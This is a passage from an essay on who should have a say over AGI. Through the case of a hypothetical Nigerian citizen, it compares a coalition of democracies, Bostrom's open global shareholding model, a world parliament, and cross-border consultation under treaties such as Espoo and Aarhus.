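A coalition that included allies on MacAskill's terms would probably make Ngozi safer from a dictator in Washington. But those allies could no longer put pressure on the United States from outside, and fewer countries could supply her with an alternative. Whether she would be better off overall would depend on the treaty.

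Countries outside a coalition would need promises that its members could not withdraw. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty gives a right to a state that has not joined it, and the parties intended the right to be irrevocable, they cannot take it away without that state's consent. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The coalition could protect its pledge on sovereignty and outsiders' access to the models in this way, and let outsiders take violations to an independent tribunal.

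More of the decisions that affect outsiders would also have to be classed as major. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes whether a country is in good standing, but not the price of access or the limits on its use. The United States could therefore make AGI too expensive for Nigerian hospitals by an ordinary vote, without declaring that Nigeria had broken any rule. If such changes needed the approval of six founders, the allies could at least block them, though outsiders would have to persuade the allies to try.

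The coalition could give outsiders power of their own by attaching votes to their shares and letting them combine those votes. At the International Monetary Fund, countries too small to have their own board seat share one with others, so they still have a director who speaks for them. If the founders also gave up one percentage point of the votes, the other countries would hold 34 percent and could block a major decision together. The United States could keep 51 percent, so it would lose very little control over ordinary matters. More than 180 governments would rarely agree, but they might if a decision threatened all of them.

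Allies could ask for these terms before they joined. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies should form its own coalition first and then negotiate with the United States, and Belfield thinks they would have some bargaining power because of their role in the chip supply chain. The allies would be tempted to use it all to get better terms for themselves. If they put off negotiating protection for outsiders until after the project had built AGI, the project might no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese materials, leaving the allies little to bargain with.

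## Letting foreigners own shares in AGI companies

A coalition would leave Ngozi dependent on governments she did not elect. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies build AGI and sell shares to anyone in the world, which would not require her country to join anything. A shareholder in Lagos would own part of the project and could vote on how to run it.

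### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's main example is an American firm he calls AGI Corp. Its shares trade on a stock exchange and are open to buyers from everywhere, including rival states such as China, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can forbid it to release a dangerous model, but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom does not say whether one such company or several would be better. He hopes that countries with a stake in an American project would feel less need to race against it or sabotage it.

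The AI industry already resembled this model when he wrote in mid-2025, and it has since moved closer. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private then. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had taken a first step towards a listing that June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

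Foreigners would have little reason to invest if the US government might seize the company once it succeeded. Bostrom thinks American property law protects them better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which American courts will then follow. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for any property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. He would add practical obstacles to seizure, such as keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys that let enough of them, acting together, shut down the American data centres.

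The Fifth Amendment protects the value of a share, but not the influence that comes with it. One of Bostrom's examples shows the difference. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and the United States seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land back. If the government nationalised AGI Corp and paid every foreign shareholder in full, the shareholders would still lose their votes.

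### What governments and poor people would get

Bostrom lists six ways in which other governments could influence an American AGI company:

1. They can buy shares, which bring votes and profits.

2. They can regulate AGI products at home and shut out companies that break local law.

3. If the company is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public good as well as profit, they can sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose.

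4. They can put diplomatic and economic pressure on the US government.

5. They can use any remedies that international agreements on AI give them.

6. As a last resort, they can seize data centres on their own territory if the United States breaks its promises.

Nigeria can already regulate products sold in Lagos and lobby Washington. Owning shares would add the votes, the profits and the right to sue.

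For people too poor to invest, Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares on their behalf and decide democratically how to vote those shares. Taxes on the profits could also pay for public services. He adds that if AGI made its owners astronomically rich, even slight generosity would be enough to provide for everyone. Someone who owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them could provide every living person with about ten solar systems. He does not rely on such generosity, and it would not give Ngozi a say.

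Buying shares on behalf of a whole country is expensive. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A 1 percent stake would have cost about $14 billion, or nearly 40 percent of Nigeria's 2025 federal budget. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, could easily afford that. Norwegians also elect the parliament that oversees their fund. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have very large funds too, but their people cannot vote out the rulers who control those funds.

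### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom argues that open shareholding would still be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity from ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone holds the same amount) to 1 (one person holds everything).

The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under a curve showing how much of the total is held by the 10 percent of people with the smallest holdings, then the 20 percent with the smallest, and so on. If all Americans hold equal stakes in a national project and nobody else holds any, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of humanity and then rises in a straight line to 1. The region under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

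The Gini coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates that share ownership is slightly more unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. On this measure, open shareholding would still distribute ownership more equally than a US national project.

Letting foreigners own shares would not clearly distribute the gains from AGI more equally than a coalition of countries would. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have 9.4 percent of the world's people. If those people all held equal stakes and outsiders held none, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.094, or about 0.91, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range for share ownership. If the members reserved 10 percent of the profits for outsiders, as in Forethought's proposed treaty, and everyone within each group received the same amount, the coefficient would fall to about 0.81.

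Bostrom's estimate may also be too low, since he has no direct measurement of share ownership worldwide. If a fifth of humanity owned shares and the coefficient among those owners was 0.7, the coefficient for all of humanity would be 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.94, which is worse than the coalition's and only slightly better than the national project's.

He expects taxes to widen the gap in favour of shareholding, because many governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. But he accepts that most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based, which in his main example is the United States.

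### Votes that follow money

Under the all-affected principle, Dana and Ngozi had equal claims to a say in whether to deploy AGI a year early. But a shareholder's votes depend only on how many shares she owns, so if Dana owned 100 voting shares and Ngozi owned none, only Dana could vote at the company's meeting.

Some states once gave richer people more voting power, much as companies give more to larger shareholders. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, and in 1849 the richest 4.7 percent chose as many electors as the poorest 82.7 percent. Few people would now call that system democratic, although it gave even poor men a vote, while a company gives none to people who own no shares.

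A company can also sell a share in its profits without giving the buyer any real power. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If AGI Corp issued one founder's share for every 1,000 ordinary ones, the founders would have half the votes and only about 0.1 percent of the profits. He would like both votes and profits to be widely distributed, but his model doesn't require this.

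Anthropic has gone further than his illustration. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, which mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google, earns the same profits but normally has no votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single Class F share, which earns nothing. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If the founders cannot agree among themselves, their share is voted the way the Class A holders voted, which makes the Class A votes decisive. Even then, the company's trust chooses most of the directors.

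If people around the world owned Class A shares in the proportions Bostrom estimates for shares in general, votes in Anthropic would be about as unequal as influence over a US national project. Because the founders hold just over half the votes, the area under the Lorenz curve for everyone else would shrink by about half, raising the Gini coefficient for votes to between 0.95 and 0.96.

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
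|---|---|
| US national project, equal stakes for Americans | 0.96 |
| Votes in Anthropic, if Class A ownership matched Bostrom's estimate | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Coalition of nine countries, equal stakes for their citizens | 0.91 |
| Share ownership in general, by Bostrom's estimate | 0.90 to 0.92 |

Many people own shares through funds, which usually vote for them. Bostrom notes that three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their power. But investors in a fund do not elect its managers. They can move their money elsewhere, and those with more money have more influence when they do.

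### American law still applies

AGI Corp would have to obey American law whoever owned it. The US government can block a foreign buyer from taking control of a sensitive company, and sometimes even from buying a large minority stake. It can also let foreigners invest on condition that they give up voting rights. Foreign governments could therefore lose their votes just as they gained enough of them to influence the company. Bostrom also suggests that the United States could offer shares with extra votes to countries that helped it restrict exports of AI chips, which would make those votes partly a reward for supporting American policy.

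Owning part of a company does not guarantee access to its products either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline (Fortune, 2026). Foreign investors' property rights did not prevent this, because nobody had taken their shares.

### Compared to what?

Bostrom grants that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, which he calls unfortunate, but he thinks they would probably have even less under a US national project or a private company that chose its own investors. A project run by the United Nations could include more people, but he doubts that powerful governments and investors would accept one, and expects it to be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies.

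This is a good reason to prefer an open company to a closed one, because allowing Ngozi to buy shares takes nothing away from her. But it does not show that shareholding satisfies a democratic claim. A villager may prefer a council chosen by fifty landowners to one chosen by a single landowner, and still object that he has no vote. A coalition is another alternative worth comparing, and Bostrom concedes that a joint project between governments might seem more legitimate than a company based in a foreign country.

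In reply to readers' comments, he adds that under his model both the company and the US government would have to approve a dangerous step, so either could veto it, whereas in a national project only the government would have to approve. The company's veto might make Ngozi safer if its managers were willing to give up profits to use it, but she could not make them do so.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. By the time Ngozi could buy a share, the company was worth roughly 1,400 times as much, so she would have to pay a high price for a say over a risk that its founders helped create. Bostrom replied that, by default, governments should not confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that they could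 tax the largest fortunes more heavily.

### What kind of say a share provides

Owning shares gives a real vote to investors who can buy many voting shares in a company that no founder or government already controls. These investors would mostly be wealthy individuals, investment funds and a few rich states. Their vote does not depend on citizenship, as a place in a coalition does, so an investor in Mumbai could have more influence than most Germans. Large investors can also expect managers to listen to them, since the company may need their money again.

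Shares alone rarely give their owners a veto. In Bostrom's model, foreign governments would get a veto mainly from holding the keys to the data centres, which they could do without owning any shares.

Smaller investors could demand a justification by suing the directors over the company's public purpose, but they would need to hold $2 million in shares. For a charity in Lagos, that means about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The charity would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Listed companies must also publish their accounts and main risks, but Ngozi can read these without owning a share.

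People who cannot afford shares would have a vote only if somebody bought voting shares for them and let them decide how to vote. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, or nearly $9 for every person on Earth, but they are Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

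## Global democracy and a world parliament

Cosmopolitan democrats would give everyone on Earth a vote on global decisions, regardless of nationality or shareholdings. The political theorists Daniele Archibugi and David Held set out this position in the 1995 book *Cosmopolitan Democracy*. If Ngozi and Dana both helped elect a world parliament with power over AGI, Ngozi's say would no longer depend on the goodwill of an allied government.

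### Cosmopolitan democracy

Held starts from the idea that people should control the conditions of their own lives. As Ghassim and Pauli (2024) explain in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, he argues that many decisions affecting those conditions are now made above the level of the state, so democratic control has to move there too. His reasoning resembles the all-affected principle, but he wants permanent layers of government instead of a new electorate for each decision. Under the principle of subsidiarity, each issue belongs to the lowest layer that can deal with it. For example, Ohio would continue to run its own schools, while a global body would handle the risk of human extinction.

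Archibugi wanted citizens to have their own global representatives, alongside their governments. Nigeria's ambassador to the UN casts one vote for the whole country, but elected Nigerian members of a world parliament could disagree with each other and side with Indians or Americans who shared their views.

Neither of them proposed abolishing states, but Held's long-term plan includes a global parliament with limited power to raise money and a gradual transfer of military force from states to regional and global bodies. Ghassim and Pauli count him among the theorists who disclaim world government but propose something close to it.

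### How a world parliament could begin

Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, American law professors, proposed a practical route in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. Twenty or thirty countries from different regions and income levels would sign a treaty and hold direct elections to a global assembly. The assembly would start with little formal power, and people in other countries would press their governments to join. MacAskill's coalition would also start small, but Falk and Strauss would choose the founding countries for their variety and let citizens elect the members.

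The group Democracy Without Borders campaigns for a UN Parliamentary Assembly. National parliaments would at first send some of their own members, and direct elections would follow. WFM Canada's *International Poll* describes the campaign's longer-term goal as a world parliament with two chambers, one for governments and one for elected members. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a consultative assembly, and no country could veto that. Binding powers would need a new treaty or a change to the Charter, which the United States could block.

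Supporters of a world parliament point to the European Parliament, which began in 1952 as an assembly of national politicians with little power. But Europeans first elected it directly in 1979, and it gained an equal say over some laws only in 1993. A world parliament that took 41 years to gain similar power would probably come too late for AGI.

### What it could decide about AGI

Subsidiarity gives a world parliament the clearest claim to two of the five decisions about AGI: whether to build and deploy it, and whether to use it against other states. No national government can confine the effects of either decision.

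Decisions about AGI's values and who can use it could be split between a world parliament and national governments. The parliament might forbid training a model to be loyal to one country, but let each country decide how the model should discuss religion in its schools. It might also guarantee that no government could cut off foreign hospitals' access to AGI, while each country kept the right to ban an AGI product at home.

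Sharing the gains is the hardest case. If seats were allocated by population, Americans would have about 42 in every 1,000, and the other members would have an obvious reason to vote to share out American AI revenue. Held's limit on raising money would give Americans some protection. A treaty could also fix the share in advance, as Forethought's does for countries in good standing.

A parliament would also need an agency to carry out its decisions. Glenn (2026), who chairs an AGI panel for a council of former General Assembly presidents, proposes a UN convention on AGI with licensing, risk tiers and red lines for developers. He also wants an observatory to warn governments of dangerous progress, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. Governments would negotiate the convention, so Ngozi would be represented only by Nigeria's diplomats unless an elected assembly also had to approve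 it.

### Three ways to allot seats

Suppose the assembly has 1,000 seats and all 193 UN members take part. It could divide the seats equally among states, in proportion to population, or in proportion to the square root of population. The table shows the results to the nearest seat.

| Country | Population | Equal seats per state | By population | By square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 5 | 179 | 46 |
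| United States | 340 million | 5 | 42 | 22 |
| Nigeria | 235 million | 5 | 29 | 19 |
| Germany | 84 million | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Iceland | 0.4 million | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Giving every country equal seats, as the General Assembly does, would treat people very unequally. An Icelander would have more than 3,600 times as much representation as an Indian, and the 97 smallest states could outvote the rest with less than 4 percent of the world's people. Forethought similarly objects that people in around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. The objection holds, although on current populations the number of such UN members is nearer 60.

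Allocating seats by population would treat people equally, but seven countries would together hold a majority of the seats, and Iceland would have none unless every state were guaranteed one.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946. He assumed that each country's delegation votes as a bloc, following the majority at home. If a country has *N* voters who choose independently and at random, each voter's chance of deciding the national result is about √(2/(π*N*)). India has about 4.3 times as many people as the United States, so an Indian is about half as likely to decide India's position as an American is to decide America's. Giving India twice as many seats makes up the difference.

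But if members vote by party or conviction, as they mostly do in the European Parliament, Penrose's reason no longer applies, and Indians get half as much representation per person as Americans. Allocating seats by population, with at least one for each state, best fits the all-affected principle when a decision exposes everyone to the same risk of death.

Forethought warns that population may become a dangerous basis for power after AGI, because one country could use artificial wombs or digital citizens to multiply its votes. It suggests fixing each country's share of the vote in advance, but admits that fixed shares could become badly out of date. An assembly could instead count only human residents and limit how much any country's share could rise in a decade.

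The nine founding countries of MacAskill's coalition start with all of its votes, but they would be a small minority in a world parliament under any of the three rules. They would have 47 seats under the first, 94 under the second and about 88 under the third.

### Dahl's doubts

Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, did not think it could lead to a democratic world body. In a 1999 essay, *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, he observed that voters in established democracies have little control over even their own country's foreign policy. The issues are remote and complicated, so leaders mostly decide. An international body would be further from its voters, who would also have less of a common identity. Dahl described international organisations as systems of bargaining among officials, and warned against calling them democratic because the word would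 give them legitimacy they had not earned.

A global electorate would dilute each person's influence. In a world parliament of 1,000 members, each member would represent 8.1 million people, compared with about 2.7 million for a member of India's lower house and 780,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives.

Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, answered sceptics of global democracy in *Is Global Democracy Possible?* (2011) by comparing the conditions that people say democracy requires, such as wealth and cultural unity, with the record of national democracies. Some countries had become democratic without them. India was poor, unequal and divided by language and religion when it held its first general election in 1951 and 1952. Koenig-Archibugi concludes that global democracy is possible, not that it is likely. India also had courts,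 a civil service and an army by then, and the world has no equivalent institutions for a parliament to control.

Dahl's standard also counts against the alternatives. If voters barely control foreign policy, Dana has little control over what the US government does with AGI abroad, and Ngozi has none. Ngozi could accept all of Dahl's criticisms of a world parliament and still prefer a diluted vote to no vote. But his warning about the label still matters, because a weak assembly that approved whatever the United States proposed could make American control look more legitimate than it was.

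### Delegates from authoritarian states

If seats were allocated by population, China would have about 175, and the Communist Party would decide who filled them. Based on the V-Dem Institute's 2025 estimate, non-democracies would send 72 percent of the members, or 54 percent if India counts as a democracy.

One remedy is to admit only members who have won free elections, but then people who cannot choose their own government would also have no representation in the assembly. Another is to admit members however they were chosen, but require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for any change to the assembly's powers. Secret ballots might let some members defy their governments' instructions. Filling some seats by lottery would stop governments from choosing who fills them, at least where they let the lottery run fairly.

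China already has a veto in the UN Security Council, which is a stronger position than 175 out of 1,000 seats in a world parliament. Replacing the Council with a world parliament would therefore reduce the Chinese government's formal power. A parliament would increase that power only on matters the Council does not decide.

### The survey behind the 64 and 31 percent

Hadshar and MacAskill infer that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism, based on their figures of 64 and 31 percent for people who would accept rule by a strong leader or the military. The figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 30,861 people in spring 2023. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) counts anyone who approved of at least one of the two systems. Support ranges from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India, with a median of 31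 percent across countries. The median matches Hadshar and MacAskill's figure for the likely members, apparently by coincidence.

Pew's article does not give the 64 percent figure, but it is consistent with a population-weighted average. India has about 42 percent of the people in the 24 countries and would contribute about 35 of the 64 points under that weighting. Without India, the average falls to about 49 percent. Weighting by population is reasonable if seats would also be allocated by population, but the gap then depends heavily on India.

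People can approve of both a strong leader and democracy. In the full results, reported in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024), a majority in every country approved of representative democracy, including 79 percent of Indians, 76 percent of Nigerians and 75 percent of Americans. Since 67 percent of Indians also approved of a strong leader free from parliament and the courts, at least 46 percent must have approved of both. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, almost nobody suggested replacing it. The share who did reached 1 percent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

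People who want a strong leader at home would find it hard to impose one on the world, since no country would have more than 18 percent of the seats in a world parliament.

In the coalition, by contrast, the United States would hold most of the votes, so American opinion matters more than the average across members. In Pew's survey, 26 percent of Americans approved of a strong leader, a higher share than in about half of the other countries surveyed. Support has since grown among Republicans, according to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026). The survey is therefore weak evidence that a global parliament would be more likely than an American-led coalition to produce a dictator.

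### Whether people want a world government

Ghassim and Pauli asked about 42,000 people in 17 countries, mostly between 2018 and 2021, whether they supported a world government. The countries contain 54 percent of humanity and include China, India, Kenya, Russia and the United States. Survey companies recruited people online, with quotas to match each country's population. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read different descriptions of a world government, to measure the effect of the wording.

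One group read only about "a world government". Another read about a democratic one, in which people worldwide would be represented through free elections or other forms of participation. A third read about one with the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments would handle other matters. A fourth read a description that combined the second and third. Respondents answered on a six-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

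| Description | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, no details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

The combined version won a majority in every country except the United States, where it got 45 percent and the version without details got 30 percent. Support for the combined version was between 75 and 82 percent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. People in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries tended to be more favourable.

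Because people were assigned to groups at random, the evidence that the details raised support is convincing, but the level of support is less certain. About two-thirds of the weight in the second column comes from China and India, where only about 2,300 people took part. Online panels also miss many of the poorest people in countries such as India and Kenya. In the last row, 28 of the 69 points come from people who only "somewhat" agreed. Respondents did not have to consider what their own country might lose, and the survey did not mention AGI.

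American answers also depend on how the question is worded. Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans favoured "global democracy", including a world parliament, so their own result does not show that American opposition is settled.

Ghassim's companion study, *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, found that most people do not think global governance is seriously undemocratic now. Many seem to like the idea of a world parliament without feeling wronged by the lack of one. This is some evidence about whether they would accept such a body, but whether they have a right to one depends on the arguments about being affected and being ruled.

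### American refusal

A world parliament with power over AGI would need American consent, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether. Forethought warns that pushing for global democracy could make any shared project less likely, leaving the United States to go ahead alone.

American opinion was once less hostile. In 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make developing the UN into a world federation an aim of US foreign policy. The atomic bomb had recently made national defence look inadequate. A serious AI accident might change minds in the same way, but the parliament might then come too late to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

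A weaker world assembly could have the power to delay the deployment of AGI but not block it. The British House of Lords has this power over most bills, which it can delay for about a year. A delay could give outsiders time to see the safety evidence and object, while the United States would keep the final decision. The United States would still worry about losing its short lead, so the delay would have to apply to Chinese developers too. That would require an agreement with China and a way to verify compliance.

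Supporters can also back both a coalition and an assembly. Allied governments could join on the condition that the project consult a world assembly before any major decision and answer its objections in public. Ngozi would then get a hearing from representatives she had helped to choose, which the coalition alone would not give her.

### What the UN has set up

In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. It found that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of them. Seven countries took part in all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Five of these are among the coalition's nine proposed founders, so the coalition would mostly give more influence to governments that already had some. Nigeria was not one of the 118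 because it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies with a wider membership in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) establishes a scientific panel of 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI. It also sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

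In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote shows that other countries can create a global forum on AI over American objections.

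The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. More than 80 of the 118 countries must have attended, even if every other UN member did too. The co-chair from El Salvador said afterwards that many governments had been eager "to finally have a say", according to the UN's transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

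They had a hearing, and the co-chairs published a summary of the discussion, which the UN describes as the co-chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document". The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell a government or company what to do about it. Neither body can license or delay a model, set its values, guarantee access to it or distribute the profits. Their mandate excludes military AI, so they cannot consider the use of AGI as a weapon.

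The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international governance, which goes a little further than a summary. But the Dialogue will still last no more than two days, and nothing agreed there will bind the United States or the companies that build the models.

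## Speaking for non-citizens: consultation, representatives and citizens' assemblies

The UN's Dialogue lets governments discuss AI for two days a year, but it does not let Ngozi respond to a particular American decision, such as the release of an AGI. Some existing laws let foreigners respond to other kinds of decision. Governments and companies can also hear from foreigners through representatives whom nobody abroad elected, or through an assembly chosen by lottery from the world's population.

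### The Espoo Convention

Under a treaty signed in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must consult the people on the other side. The country must give them an opportunity to take part "equivalent" to the one it gives its own public, according to the current text in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). The treaty applies to a list of projects that includes nuclear power stations, oil refineries and large dams. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention shows 44 states and the European Union as parties. The United States signed the treaty in 1991 but never ratified it.

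Suppose a similar treaty covered AGI and bound the United States, and a company needed a federal agency's approval to train one. The steps would be as follows:

1. The agency tells Nigeria about the plan no later than it tells Americans, and includes what it knows about the effects abroad.

2. Nigeria replies that it wants to take part. If it misses the deadline, it loses its right to the remaining steps.

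3. The agency sends Nigeria an assessment of the likely harm, the alternatives and the gaps in the evidence.

4. The two governments make sure that Nigerians can read the assessment. Ngozi can send her objections to Washington directly or through her own government.

5. The governments discuss ways to reduce the danger, and may discuss not training the model at all.

6. The agency takes "due account" of the comments, makes its decision and sends Nigeria its reasons.

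7. If either government learns something important about the danger before training starts, it must tell the other, and Nigeria can ask for talks on whether to change the decision.

A later decision to release the model would go through the same steps, this time with test results. Ngozi would get a hearing and a justification, but neither she nor Nigeria could stop the project.

The existing treaty would do little about AGI even if the United States ratified it. Its list of projects does not include training a model, although it would cover a large gas power station built to run the computers. The treaty also excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature", so an American official could argue that it does not cover the risk of human extinction because that risk threatens everyone. Job losses would count only if they resulted from damage to the environment. The treaty lets governments withhold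 information to protect trade secrets or national security, and an American agency could give either reason for keeping an AGI's test results secret.

Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are parties to the treaty, so half of the allies in MacAskill's proposed coalition have already accepted that foreigners deserve a hearing on some dangerous projects. If they insisted on the same rule for the coalition, people outside it would get a hearing, which allied votes alone would not give them.

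### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 the British government approved a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in south-west England. It had concluded that the plant was unlikely to have significant effects abroad, so it did not formally notify neighbouring countries. The case exposed a weakness in the treaty, which lets the country that wants a project make the first judgement about whether foreigners need to be told about it.

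The Consultation Institute reports that An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the approval of the Hinkley nuclear development in the British courts, which dismissed the claim. International bodies were more sympathetic but slower. In March 2017, *UK asked to pause Hinkley nuclear reactor development by UN* (Smith, 2017) reported that a UN committee had asked Britain to suspend work while it established whether notifying other countries would be useful. The parties to the Espoo Convention met in Minsk that June but endorsed no decision, according to the campaign group Bankwatch.

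Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, had more success under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. She complained in 2013 that Germans had no chance to take part, and the treaty's compliance committee agreed with her on 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes the committee's view that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small".

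The British government still denied that it had broken the Espoo Convention. *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), a letter to Germany from the business department, BEIS, offered Germans 12 weeks to comment, more than four years after the government had approved the plant. Construction continued throughout the dispute. The parties adopted a decision on Britain's compliance only in February 2019, by a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019).

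Britain handled its next plant, Sizewell C, differently. Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* records that Britain notified Ireland in July 2020, the Irish public was consulted nationwide, and Ireland received the decision in July 2022. The Hinkley complaints may well have contributed to the change, but they did not help the people who objected to Hinkley itself.

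A reactor takes more than a decade to build, so even a late ruling could in theory have affected it, but a company could train and release an AGI within months. The Aarhus committee's standard would help only if somebody applied it before the release. Under that standard, an agency that thought an AGI was very probably safe would still have to consider what would happen if that judgment were wrong.

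### Comments on American rules

American regulators already have to consider comments from abroad. The European Parliament's *Transparency, Public Consultation Practices and Government Accountability* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency proposing a rule to give the public enough information to respond, and to consider the comments it receives. A typical notice, such as one from the U.S. Department of Justice, invites comments from "interested persons", and the law does not require commenters to be American.

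If an agency ignores a serious objection, a court can strike down the rule. Ngozi might find it hard to bring such a case from Lagos, but Dana could bring it and rely on an objection Ngozi had raised.

The law exempts rules that involve foreign affairs or the military, which are often the ones that matter most to foreigners. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, treats its own rules as exempt, although its *31 C.F.R. § 501.804* (1997) lets any interested person ask it to change one. Congress has exempted most export controls too.

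An agency can still ask for comments on an exempt rule. The Commerce Department did so in January 2025 for its AI Diffusion rule, which tightened controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). But people were commenting on a decision the government had already made, since the rule took effect on 13 January and comments were due by 15 May (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

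DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, complained that the rule put Poland, Portugal and several other European countries in a second tier, which limited the chips they could buy. Most other countries, including Nigeria, were also in that tier, while all eight allies in MacAskill's coalition were in the top one. Those allies therefore had little reason of their own to object to the limits on other countries.

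Two days before the deadline for comments, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because of the harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries. The written comments may have contributed to the decision, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also describes opposition from EU officials and from executives in the chip and AI industries, who had other ways to make themselves heard.

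These procedures would not apply to a company's own decision to train an AGI, because that is not a government rule. If Congress required a licence, the agency would normally have to take comments on the general licensing rules but not on each model. Congress could require the agency to take comments on each AGI, from anyone in the world, and to answer the main objections before granting approval.

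### Seats in another country's legislature

In 1997 the political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed that democracies give each other a few seats in their legislatures. The idea suits neighbours whose decisions affect each other about equally. A Danish member of the Swedish parliament could have challenged the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and Swedes would have had a member in the Danish one in return.

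The US House of Representatives already has members who cannot vote on the final passage of bills. They represent Washington, DC, and American territories such as Guam, and they can speak, introduce bills and sit on committees. A Nigerian delegate with the same rights could question the head of an AI company at a hearing and propose changes to a bill on licensing AGI. Giving that delegate a full vote would require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution requires House members to be US citizens.

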